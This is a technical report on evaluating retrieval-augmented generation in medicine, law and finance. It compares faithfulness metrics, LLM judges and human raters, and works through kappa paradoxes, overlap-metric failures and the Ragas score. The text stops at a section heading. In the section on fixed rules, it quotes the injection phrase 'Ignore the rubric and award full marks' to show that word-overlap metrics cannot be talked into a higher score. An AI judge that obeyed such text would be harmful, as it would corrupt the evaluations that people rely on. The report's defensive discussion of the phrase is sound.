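# Evaluating retrieval-augmented generation in medicine, law and finance: faithfulness metrics, LLM judges and human raters

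## What faithfulness is and how a judge is compared with human raters

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages relevant to a query and a large language model (LLM) writes an answer from them. Developers use it where the answer depends on documents outside the model's training data, such as a hospital's patient records, a body of case law or a company's filings. The model can still write things that are not in the passages. Faithfulness is the degree to which the claims in an answer are supported by the source documents the system received.

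Human raters can measure faithfulness by comparing an answer with its sources. They are slow, so developers often use an automatic score instead. Some automatic scores follow a fixed rule, such as counting shared words. Others come from an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another system's output. Researchers validate an automatic score by comparing it with human ratings of the same items, but a useless judge can get an excellent result depending on which statistic they choose.

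### From documents to answer

*RAG-Enhanced Open SLMs for Hypertension Management Chatbots* (Aguzzi, Magnini and colleagues, 2025) uses the basic mechanism of retrieval-augmented generation in a chatbot for people managing high blood pressure at home. Its knowledge base holds 1,473 short records of patients' questions and suitable replies. An embedding model turns each record into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. When a patient asks a question, the same model turns it into a vector q, and the system picks the records whose vectors d have the highest cosine similarity to it, q·d / (‖q‖‖d‖), which runs from −1 to 1. The system appends these records to the question and passes everything to the language model. BM25, an older way to choose records, ranks them by how often the query's words occur in them and how rare those words are in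 the whole collection.

Longer documents must first be split into chunks, and many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved chunks and forwards only the best. Every stage can fail. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) draws its list from three case studies, one of them biomedical. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to sixteen error types, sorted by the stage that causes them. In one of its cases, the splitting step cut off the sentence naming a company's new online booking platform, and the system answered that the source did not specify the platform. In another, a user asked which of two defendants, tried in different courts, had the longer sentence. The system retrieved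 the passage giving one defendant's eight years, but the reranker placed it below the cutoff, and the answer named the other defendant's four years as the longer term. The generator can also fail when the retrieved text is good. When asked for a patient's medical history, it reported Parkinson's disease, which the retrieved text did not mention.

Only the Parkinson's answer is clearly unfaithful. The answer about the booking platform described its chunk accurately, so a rater who saw only that chunk would have to judge the answer faithful.

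Many systems also cite their sources, but the terms for evaluating citations are inconsistent. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct when the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only when the document also caused the model to write it. A model can instead answer from memory and then attach a document that agrees, as it did for up to 57% of citations in the paper's experiment. Detecting this requires examining how the model produced the answer. Most evaluations make the simpler check of whether a passage supports a claim fully, partially or not at all.

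### Faithful and still wrong

An answer can deserve a perfect faithfulness score and still be wrong. Suppose a clinic's document store still holds the World Health Organization's 2015 guideline on hepatitis B, and a doctor asks whether to start a particular patient on antiviral drugs. The system retrieves the 2015 criteria, accurately reports that the patient does not meet them, and cites the page. The retrieved text fully supports every claim, but the answer is wrong if the current guideline recommends treating the patient.

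The case is invented, but real answers do draw on outdated guidance. *The Impact of Access to Clinical Guidelines on LLM‐Based Treatment Recommendations* found that OpenAI's GPT-4 mostly followed the 2015 hepatitis B guideline until the researchers supplied the latest one. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, gives an example in which the clinical answer tool OpenEvidence followed guidelines from 2018 instead of using precise laboratory measurements.

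Correctness is a separate property. An answer is correct if it is true, or matches an expert's reference answer, regardless of what the system retrieved. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out that an answer can also be correct when its citations fail to support it. Raters need explicit instructions to keep correctness and faithfulness separate. In the validation study for *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and scoring RAG systems, annotators were told to judge support using only the supplied context, not their own knowledge.

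Authors differ in how they separate faithfulness from correctness. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*, note that work on summarisation checks output against the source, whereas work on open question answering needs a reference answer. A study of open question answering may therefore report "faithfulness" but measure what this report calls correctness.

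Completeness is separate from faithfulness and measures whether an answer contains everything an expert considers necessary. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM to turn the discharge summaries of 52 hospital patients with psychiatric diagnoses into dated timelines, and then into shorter summaries. An LLM judge put all 52 shorter summaries in the top band for faithfulness, but an automatic count found that they contained only about half of the medical concepts in the source (recall 0.519). Some of the omissions were deliberate, since the instructions excluded laboratory values and most past history. The judge could not detect the rest because it scored only the claims in each summary.

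An answer is relevant if it addresses the question. When asked to summarise the facts of a defendant's crimes, Leung and colleagues' system instead gave the verdict and the life sentence, which were in the documents but did not answer the question.

### Rare errors, uneven harm, scarce raters

Medicine, law and finance are safety-critical because a wrong answer can injure someone or make them lose a case or money. Validating an LLM judge is also difficult in these fields.

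Errors are rare. Clinicians checking Zhang and colleagues' timelines corrected 629 errors among 15,891 events, or 3.96%. At that rate, a reviewer must read about 2,500 events to find 100 errors. The errors also differ greatly in how much they could harm a patient, but a plain error rate counts them equally. One was a missing date of birth, while others added "twice daily" to a drug for which the note gave no dosing.

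In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 studies, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe expert annotation as the gold standard but slow and expensive, which limits both the size of datasets and the pace of evaluation. A researcher could balance a test set by discarding most of the faithful examples, but Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) observe in *Balanced Accuracy* that this wastes labels already paid for. The test set is therefore usually small and dominated by one label, and the common measures of agreement behave very differently on such a set.

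### The measures

When a judge and a human each label the same claims "supported" or "unsupported", the human's labels serve as the reference, and "unsupported" is the positive class. The number of true positives (TP) is the number of unsupported claims the judge flags, and the number of false negatives (FN) is the number it misses. True negatives (TN) count the supported claims it passes, and false positives (FP) count the supported claims it flags.

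| Measure | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | pₒ = items with the same label / all items | How much agreement the label frequencies alone would produce |
| Cohen's kappa | κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = Σ p₁ₖp₂ₖ | High raw agreement, when one label dominates |
| Gwet's AC1 | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₑ = Σ πₖ(1 − πₖ) / (q − 1) | Failure on the rare label |
| Krippendorff's alpha | α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | Which rater is the odd one out |
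| Pearson correlation | r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²] | A constant offset or a stretched scale |
| Spearman correlation | ρ = Pearson's r computed on ranks | An offset, and the size of the gaps between scores |
| Kendall correlation | τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1) / 2] | How far the judge's scores lie from the human ones |
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | False alarms |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | Missed errors |
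| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | Which of the two kinds of mistake the judge makes |

In the formulas for kappa and AC1, pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa estimates it from p₁ₖ and p₂ₖ, the shares of items that each rater puts in category k. AC1 uses πₖ, the average of those two shares, and q, the number of categories. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement Dₒ with the disagreement Dₑ expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and on ordered scales, where small disagreements count less than large ones. For Kendall's τ, C is the number of pairs of items that the judge and the human put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. The variant τ-b adjusts for ties, which are common when raters use a five-point scale.

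### When nearly every claim is supported

Suppose human raters find 95 of 100 claims supported, and a judge labels all 100 "supported" without reading them. The judge agrees with the raters on 95% of the claims. Chance agreement is also 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, so kappa is (0.95 − 0.95) / (1 − 0.95) = 0. The judge detects none of the 5 unsupported claims (sensitivity 0) and correctly labels all 95 supported ones (specificity 1), so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as expected from random guessing.

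Gwet's AC1 for the same judge is 0.947. The average share of "supported" labels is 0.975, so AC1 estimates chance agreement at 2 × 0.975 × 0.025 ≈ 0.049 and stays close to the raw agreement. This is a concern when reading medical evaluations, because authors often report AC1 precisely when kappa is low.

Kappa can be close to zero even when two raters agree on most items, if they give nearly all of them the same label. Statisticians have long called this a paradox of kappa. In *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions and answers in Bangla, two raters each marked 95% of the pairs "agree" and gave the same label to 90.4% of them. With each rater using "agree" that often, they would be expected to give the same label to 90.5% by chance, so kappa was −0.011, while AC1 was 0.894. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which covers extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, two annotators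 gave every item the top mark on one scale, so kappa was undefined.

A kappa near zero might mean that the judge cannot tell supported statements from unsupported ones, or that nearly all the statements in the test set belong to one class. A comparison in *ragR* helps to distinguish these explanations. An LLM judge and two humans labelled the same 175 statements from answers about a social media policy. The judge agreed with the humans on 93.1% of them, with a kappa of −0.010 and an AC1 of 0.926. The two humans agreed with each other on 95.4%, only slightly more, but their kappa was 0.615 because they picked out many of the same unsupported statements. Class imbalance alone therefore cannot explain the judge's low kappa. The rare class contained few statements, so the exact values are rough, but the judge's kappa was also lower than the humans' on an anatomy textbook (0.257 against 0.604)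 and on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* (0.303 against 0.749).

Agreement on errors alone is more informative than either AC1 or kappa. It is twice the number of items that both raters flag as errors, divided by the total number of flags from the two raters. For Zhang and colleagues' timelines, the judge and the clinicians reached an AC1 of 0.972 and a kappa of 0.655. Their agreement was 0.986 on correct events and 0.669 on errors. For changes of meaning alone, AC1 was 0.999, but agreement on errors was 0.611.

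Milder skew also inflates percent agreement. Li and colleagues cite a study of patient education and discharge summaries in which raw agreement was 80% but kappa was 0.59. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, and found that "85% agreement" there corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that gap is an artefact, because their agreement figure excludes pairs that humans called ties.

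Collot and colleagues would replace kappa with balanced accuracy for choosing judges. In their example, two judges assess 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a rule. Judge A caught 63 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses; judge B caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. B has the higher plain accuracy (0.90 to 0.85), even though it missed 36 violations to A's 20. A scores higher on balanced accuracy (0.81 to 0.75).

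They object that kappa measures how consistently two raters label things, when what matters is accuracy against the truth. This is persuasive where a trusted label exists. But the truth about a claim in a discharge summary is usually whatever one or more clinicians decided, and clinicians disagree. A study still has to show that its human raters agree with each other before a judge's sensitivity against their labels means much.

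Balanced accuracy also gives the two error rates equal weight. This suits comparing models, the use Collot and colleagues have in mind, better than it suits a hospital, where a missed dosing error may do far more harm than a false alarm. False alarms still matter, though. If 5% of claims were unsupported, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 would flag 135 of every 1,000 claims, 95 of them wrongly. It is safer to report sensitivity and specificity separately, and both are needed to correct the measured error rate for the judge's mistakes.

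### Perfect correlation, wrong scores

Correlation suits judges that give numerical scores instead of yes-or-no labels, but it has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't detect scores that are consistently too high or too low. If human raters score four answers 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for faithfulness, and a judge scores them 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations all equal 1, even though the judge scores every answer 0.2 too high. A hospital that released only answers scoring 0.9 or more would release two of the four based on the judge's scores and none based on the human scores.

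Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, also show that a judge can correlate with humans without agreeing with them. Their illustrative judge marks 0.3 points too low, and has a correlation of 0.95 with humans but a kappa of only 0.45. Because high correlation does not guarantee agreement at the pass/fail threshold, the German legal benchmark *BenGER* (2026) also reports a kappa for that decision, along with the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between judge and human marks. Correlation is still needed alongside absolute error, because a judge that gives every script a middling mark may stay close to the humans on average and still fail to tell good work from poor. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) raises this concern for exam marking.

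Zhang and colleagues' judge reported 262 errors in the 52 patient summaries, and human reviewers upheld 39 of them. The Spearman correlation between the two error counts was still 0.77, because the judge mostly reported the most errors in the worst summaries. They conclude that the judge can sort summaries for review but that nobody should quote its counts as error rates. The correlation may somewhat overstate how well the judge ranks summaries, because the reviewers worked from its list of findings and errors missing from that list could not enter the comparison.

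### Agreement with which humans

Human alignment, the match between a judge's verdicts and those of human raters on the same items, also depends on who the raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one LLM judge with two panels that had scored the same 1,600 news summaries. Averaged over four qualities, the judge's correlation was 0.55 with three experts and 0.04 with five crowdworkers. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because each crowdworker's scores correlated at about 0.62 with the rest of their panel, which suggests that the crowdworkers were consistently rating something different from what the experts rated. The panels also followed different procedures, with the experts seeing one another's scores before a second round, so expertise may not account for the whole gap.

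Experts can disagree with each other, so a judge's measured agreement with them depends on how their ratings are combined. Li and colleagues report a healthcare study in which a judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of experts on 51%.

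## Word-overlap and similarity metrics compared with human ratings

Heuristic metrics score text automatically by a fixed rule, without judging its meaning. They are older than LLM judges, and researchers still report the two together. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) uses two heuristic metrics and an LLM judge to study how padding and overconfident diagnoses in AI-written notes affect the models that later read them.

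Most heuristic metrics compare an answer with a reference answer, usually one that an expert wrote. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) therefore separates them from faithfulness metrics, which measure whether the source supports the text. A high score against a reference is at best evidence that the answer is correct, not that it is faithful to the source.

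### How the scores work

Exact match scores an answer 1 if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. It suits yes-or-no questions and questions whose answer is a single name. Lexical match scores an answer 1 if the reference appears anywhere in it.

Token F1 gives an answer partial credit for the words it shares with the reference. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R). Small text-processing choices affect the score. For example, *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) lowercases both texts and splits them only at spaces, so "30" and "30." count as different words.

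ROUGE was developed for summaries and comes in several versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Many papers report the F1 version, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) defines ROUGE as recall alone, so scores from two papers may not be comparable.

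BLEU comes from machine translation and is based on precision. For each length n from one to four words, it finds pₙ, the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then combines them as

BLEU = BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ),

where the weights wₙ are usually 1/4 each. BP is a penalty for short answers. It equals 1 if the answer's length c exceeds the reference's length r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

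BERTScore matches words by similarity instead of requiring them to be identical, so "under" in an answer can earn credit for matching "below" in the reference. A language model, originally BERT, turns each word in both texts into a vector that depends on the surrounding words. The metric then calculates the cosine similarity between each answer word and each reference word. Precision is the average of the best match for each answer word, recall is the average of the best match for each reference word, and F1 combines the two.

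Embedding cosine similarity represents each sentence or text as a single vector and compares vectors with the same formula that a retriever uses to match questions with documents. It can compare the answer with a reference or with the retrieved passages. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares answers with passages, linking sentences to passages when their similarity reaches 0.4.

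### A dangerous answer with a high score

Suppose the reference answer is "Do not give metformin if eGFR is below 30". Metformin is a diabetes drug, and eGFR is an estimate of kidney function. One system answers "Give metformin if eGFR is below 30", and another answers "Metformin is contraindicated at an eGFR under 30".

The reference has nine words. All seven words of the dangerous answer occur in the reference, so its precision is 7/7, its recall is 7/9 and its ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.875. The safe answer has eight words and shares four with the reference (metformin, is, eGFR and 30), so its precision is 4/8, its recall is 4/9 and its F1 is about 0.47. The other overlap metrics also wrongly score the dangerous answer above the safe one.

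| Metric | Dangerous answer | Safe paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 (F1) | 0.875 | 0.471 |
| ROUGE-2 (F1) | 0.857 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L (F1) | 0.875 | 0.353 |
| BLEU | 0.751 | 0 |

BERTScore and cosine similarity would score the paraphrase higher, but they may not penalise the missing "not" enough. Malin and colleagues note in their review that sentences can have very similar embeddings merely because they are about the same subject.

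Small changes other than negation can also reverse an answer's meaning. In "Give 5 mg of warfarin once daily", changing 5 to 50 or milligrams to micrograms is a serious error, but either change leaves six of the seven words intact, for a ROUGE-1 of 0.857. A wrong month in a filing deadline or "fell" for "rose" in an earnings summary also changes only one word. If a court ordered Smith to pay Jones and the answer has Jones paying Smith, the words are all the same and ROUGE-1 is 1.0. The problem is worse in longer answers, where one wrong word in a 200-word summary lowers the score by about 0.005.

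### Correlation with clinicians' ratings

These examples are invented, and a metric that fails on them might still rank ordinary answers well. *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases* (Zhao, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 25 questions about complex lymphatic anomalies. Seven language models answered each question, and three specialist physicians scored the 175 answers for accuracy from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them. The physicians agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement on numerical scores) of 0.852. GPT-4's answers scored highest, so the researchers used them as reference answers for the other 150.

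BERTScore had a Spearman correlation of 0.406 with the physicians' average scores, ahead of BLEU (0.361), ROUGE-L (0.325) and METEOR (0.240), an overlap metric that also matches word stems and synonyms. A GPT-4 judge with the same references reached 0.758. The judge may have benefited from references that GPT-4 had written, but its correlation stayed above 0.65 without them.

The metrics were also unreliable for comparing whole models. Physicians gave DeepSeek-R1-8B the lowest average rating of the six models (2.64) and Mistral-7B the second highest (3.43), but DeepSeek had the higher METEOR score (0.25 versus 0.21). The six models' average BERTScores were all between 0.84 and 0.88, a narrow range that makes it hard to set a pass mark.

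The evidence is less one-sided in *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection of 16,041 expert judgements of answers to medical questions in English and Chinese. ROUGE-L was weak on all three English datasets, with Spearman correlations of 0.12 to 0.23. BERTScore did much better on one of them, a set of 233 answers to consumer health questions, where its correlation was 0.48, slightly above the best LLM judge's 0.46. However, BERTScore was poor at deciding which of two systems had answered better. It matched the human verdict 29% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o. The study counted BERTScores within 0.05 of each other as a tie, which probably created many false ties because the metric's scores fall in a narrow range.

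The Chinese results suggest that the raters' instructions matter. For these, an expert with medical training judged how consistent each answer was with the reference, which is close to what the metrics measure. BERTScore did better than every LLM judge on skin questions (0.42 against at most 0.39) and on questions from online consultations (0.39 against at most 0.31). On wound questions it scored only 0.12, against 0.39 for GPT-4o.

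A weak correlation between metric scores and human ratings can also reflect the references and the raters. Yim, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, studied text for tumour boards, the meetings at which cancer specialists discuss a patient. Oncologists often gave high marks to model summaries that differed greatly from their own. One wrote a much more detailed summary than the model's and still gave the model 5 out of 5 on every scale. Another gave the model full marks for factual accuracy even though it placed the tumour in the left upper lobe of the lung and the oncologist's own reference described a biopsy from the right upper lobe.

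On those summaries, the LLM judge did little better than ROUGE. The gap was wider when the task was to predict the board's recommendations, where fewer answers were acceptable.

| Ratings | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Skin, English (*MORQA*) | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Consumer health, English (*MORQA*) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
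| Wounds, English (*MORQA*) | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Skin cancer summaries, Essen (Yim, Damm and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.27 | – | 0.32 |
| Lymphoma and prostate cancer recommendations, Washington (Yim, Damm and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.27 | – | 0.69 |

All figures are Spearman correlations. The judge is GPT-4 in the first row, GPT-4o in the *MORQA* rows and another GPT model in the tumour-board rows.

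*MedHELM* (2025), a benchmark suite for medical tasks, also found a small gap. On patient communication and clinical notes, the intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.36 for ROUGE-L, 0.44 for BERTScore and 0.47 for a panel of LLM judges. Pairs of clinicians averaged 0.43, but this is a harder test, because the panel was compared with the average of several clinicians' ratings, which is steadier than one person's.

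Together, the studies give little reason to use ROUGE or BLEU to measure medical accuracy. BERTScore is usually better, but its advantage varies too much between datasets to assume it will hold on a new one.

Researchers who build hallucination detectors often label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checked this rule against three annotators on 200 answers to general-knowledge questions. ROUGE caught 96% of the wrong answers, as did an LLM judge. But 60% of the answers ROUGE flagged were correct, compared with 26% of those the judge flagged. The sample deliberately included cases on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed, so these rates may not hold for ordinary answers. Length was part of the problem, since answers longer than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were correct.

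### Combining several metrics

If each metric measures something different, a combination might do better than any one of them. *Faithfulness metric fusion* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, December 2025) tested this on answers and summaries from a small Llama model. People rated about 100 items in each domain from 1 to 5 by comparing them with a reference answer, which they treated as right even if it was out of date. The ratings therefore do not measure whether retrieved passages support the text.

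The researchers then trained an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns how much each metric should contribute and sums the contributions. Its inputs included scores from LLM judges, ROUGE, BERTScore, exact and lexical match, and metrics that turn sentences into concept graphs and compare them.

| Domain | Best single metric | Fused metric | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.815 | 0.820 | 0.005 |
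| Long answers | 0.659 | 0.795 | 0.136 |
| Questions about a conversation | 0.461 | 0.507 | 0.046 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.578 | 0.581 | 0.003 |

Only the gain on long answers is large, and it is uncertain. With 100 items, a correlation of 0.659 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.76. The fused scores come from a smaller held-out set, while the single-metric scores match those for the full set, so the two columns cover different items. The weights are also hard to interpret. Graph scores received the largest share of the weight in three of the four domains despite correlating weakly with the ratings on their own, perhaps because there were so many versions.

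The fused metric needs human ratings from each new domain and still includes an LLM judge, so it does not replace either. An LLM judge was the best single metric in three domains. The exception was questions about a conversation, where lexical match was best.

*When Reasoning Hurts* (2026), a study of clinical notes, takes a simpler approach and averages seven overlap and similarity metrics with equal weights. This needs no human ratings and reduces the influence of any one metric. However, averaging cannot remove an error that the metrics share. In the metformin example, every overlap metric that scores the two answers differently gives the better score to the dangerous one.

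### Comparing the answer with its source

Overlap metrics measure faithfulness better when they compare the answer with the source. In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023) had graduate students judge whether the relevant passage fully supported each of 544 answers. They tested K-Precision, the share of an answer's words that occur in that passage, against these human labels. Its Spearman correlation with them was 0.50, compared with 0.55 for a GPT-4 judge and 0.24 for a GPT-3.5 judge.

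The correlation depended on the direction of the comparison. F1 against the same passage had a correlation of −0.10, and BERTScore F1 had a correlation of about zero. F1 also lowers an answer's score for leaving out parts of the passage, even though a good short answer doesn't need to cover all of it.

K-Precision still matches words without checking their meaning. If the metformin guideline is the source, the dangerous answer scores a perfect 1.0 and the safe paraphrase scores 0.5. In one of the human-labelled examples, the passage gave a dragonfly's average cruising speed as 9.9 miles per hour and the model wrote "about 10-15". Most of the surrounding words matched, but the raters marked the answer only partially supported. A low K-Precision is a reason to read an answer closely, but the metric cannot show that an answer is safe.

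Embedding similarity does not reliably separate faithful answers from hallucinations either. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) built a detector from the cosine similarity between answer and source, an entailment model and a word-level similarity score, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations. When Sinha made false answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the detector caught 96% of them with no false alarms. On HaluEval, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers, it caught 94.5% but also flagged every faithful answer. Cosine similarity alone did no better. On RAGTruth, a set of model outputs with human labels, the detector flagged 88% of the faithful outputs.

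A GPT-4o-mini judge flagged 7% of HaluEval's faithful answers but missed a third of the false ones. Sinha estimated that the embedding detector would still flag about 78% of faithful answers if it were set to miss the same share of false ones. Embeddings easily detect a swapped answer because it is usually about something else, but a plausible false answer stays on the subject. Cosine similarity can do better elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.622 in tests of the RAGalyst evaluation framework, but a developer should not rely on a detector that has only passed a test with swapped answers.

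### What fixed rules are good for

Heuristic metrics are cheap and repeatable, and persuasive wording cannot talk them into a higher score. Cost matters less than it used to, since Zhao and colleagues paid about $0.0023 per answer for their GPT-4o judge, or $23 for 10,000 answers. Repeatability is a stronger reason to use heuristic metrics. Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-4o judge 50 times on each answer at temperature zero, a setting meant to minimise randomness. Most scores barely moved, but one answer about whether a disease is hereditary, which the physicians had given a 5, received a 5 in 52% of runs, a 3 in 14% and a 1 in 34%. The four open-weight judges returned the same score every time, so this instability is not inherent to LLM judges.

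An overlap metric also has no instructions for an answer to override. If an answer includes "Ignore the rubric and award full marks", ROUGE counts it as seven more words, few of which are likely to match. Developers can still manipulate the score, even by accident. Stating the correct metformin answer twice lowers its ROUGE-1 F1 from 1.0 to 0.667, but a recall-only score stays at 1.0 however much padding is added.

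Some LLM judges do not beat simple metrics. Without reference answers, the DeepSeek-R1-14B judge in Zhao and colleagues' study had a correlation of 0.183 with the physicians, below all four heuristic metrics. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar dependence on references. Its judge's correlations with experts were 0.68 to 0.87 with a reference, but only 0.01 to 0.27 without one. Correlations for the text-similarity metrics ranged from −0.17 to 0.45. A heuristic baseline is therefore worth reporting, because it shows whether an LLM judge improves on a cheaper metric.

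Word-overlap metrics are most useful when the question is about wording. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* used ROUGE-L to measure how closely physicians' final notes followed an LLM's draft. The final notes scored 0.83 against the drafts and 0.69 against notes that physicians had written by hand. ROUGE-L is a direct measure here because the question is how much the texts overlap.

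The same is true of several narrow checks on a RAG answer:

- **Copied figures.** A program can look for each number, unit and date in the retrieved passages. It would catch a 50 mg dose if the passages mention only 5 mg, but not a correct dose attached to the wrong drug. It would also flag a harmless conversion from 500 mg to 0.5 g.
- **Citations.** A program can look up a cited judgment or company filing in a database. An invented one fails, though a real one may still not support the claim.
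- **Quotations.** In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, an LLM judge that reported a diagnosis in a summary had to quote the words naming it, and a program checked the quotation. This prevents the judge from inventing its evidence, but not from misreading it.

Such checks can run on every answer before an LLM judge or a person sees it. Some kinds of answer must pass them, but passing alone never shows that the source supports a claim.

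### Why retrieval scores do not measure the answer

Developers often report Recall@k, the share of the relevant passages that the system finds among its top k results. This score depends only on retrieval, so two systems with the same retriever have the same Recall@k even if one copies the passages accurately and the other contradicts them.

For their test of correctness, Adlakha and colleagues selected 1,200 answers for which the retriever had found the relevant passage. Human raters still judged 239 of them, or 20%, to be incorrect. An answer can also faithfully repeat a poor passage. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of a RAG system in commercial use, people rated faithfulness at 4.78 out of 5 but retrieval quality at 4.21. Recall@k can help a developer find out why an answer failed, but only after someone has checked the answer.

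## The Ragas faithfulness score on financial documents

Ragas, short for Retrieval Augmented Generation Assessment, is a software library that has an LLM check an answer against its source one claim at a time. This should catch errors that word overlap misses, such as a deleted "not" or "fell" in place of "rose". The paper *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduced the library as a way to score systems without reference answers. *Bypassing Document Ingestion* (2026), a paper on financial question answering, describes it as gradually becoming a standard in industry and research.

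Financial documents are a hard test for the method. Many answers are single numbers, and the reader has to calculate many of them because they don't appear in the filing.

### Splitting and checking

Ragas scores an answer in two steps. In the first, the LLM receives the question and the answer and breaks the answer into short statements. In the second, it receives the retrieved text and the statements, and decides whether each statement follows from the text. If S is the set of statements and V is the subset the LLM judges supported, the faithfulness score is

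F = |V| / |S|.

The Ragas documentation page *Faithfulness* gives an example in which the source describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. Ragas splits the answer "Einstein was born in Germany on 20th March 1879" into one statement about the place and one about the date. The source supports only the statement about the place, so the score is 0.5.

The prompts affect what counts as a claim and what counts as support. *RAGASのプロンプトを理解する* (2025), a developer's guide to the prompts in version 0.3, shows that the splitting prompt instructs the LLM to avoid pronouns so that each statement makes sense on its own. In the checking step, the LLM gives a reason and then a verdict, which is 1 if the statement can be "directly inferred" from the context and 0 if it cannot, with no option for partial support. Users can replace the LLM in this step with HHEM, a small classifier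 that the company Vectara trained to detect hallucinations.

Es and colleagues tested Ragas on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction and once without any source. Two annotators chose the more faithful answer in each pair and agreed about 95% of the time. Ragas, using GPT-3.5, matched the annotators' choices in 95% of pairs. ChatGPT matched them in 72% of pairs when asked to score each answer from 0 to 10, and in 54% when asked to pick the better answer directly, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

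Splitting answers into claims therefore helped considerably, but the test was easy. The model could not have known about such recent events, so an answer written without the page would usually contain far more unsupported material than one written with it. An analyst more often needs to know whether one figure in an otherwise accurate answer is wrong. Comparing answers in pairs also cannot show whether a score of, say, 0.8 is high enough to accept an answer safely.

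### A margin that appears nowhere in the filing

Suppose a company's filing reports revenue of $400 million for 2023 and $480 million for 2024. It also reports operating income of $72 million for 2024, but not the operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue. A system answers: "Revenue was $400 million in 2023 and $480 million in 2024. Operating income in 2024 was $72 million, a margin of 15%."

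The LLM might split this into four claims, one for each number. The filing states the first three. The fourth is also right, since 72 / 480 = 0.15, but the judge must find the correct two figures and divide them to confirm it. The instruction to accept whatever can be "directly inferred" does not specify whether a calculation counts.

Now suppose another system gives the same answer with a margin of 18%. The two scores depend on how the judge treats calculated figures:

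| Judge's treatment of the margin | Correct answer (15%) | Wrong answer (18%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the division | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Accepts only figures stated in the filing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accepts any plausible margin | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the judge that does the division can tell the answers apart. A developer could not tell which kind of judge they have from an average score over many answers. A better test is to alter some correctly calculated figures, then count how many altered and how many unaltered figures the judge accepts.

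The formula also gives every claim equal weight, even though the margin may be the only claim that matters to an investor. If the wrong answer added six accurate claims about the company's offices and auditor, its score under either of the first two judges would rise to 9/10. With a pass mark of 0.8, the judge that accepts only stated figures would then reject the short correct answer and pass the padded wrong one.

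Derived figures are easier to check if the developer requires the system to show its working. The judge can then compare the 72 and the 480 with the filing, while an ordinary program does the division. The judge must still decide whether the system chose the right inputs, because a system that used net income instead of operating income could divide correctly and still report the wrong margin.

### One-number answers on FinanceBench

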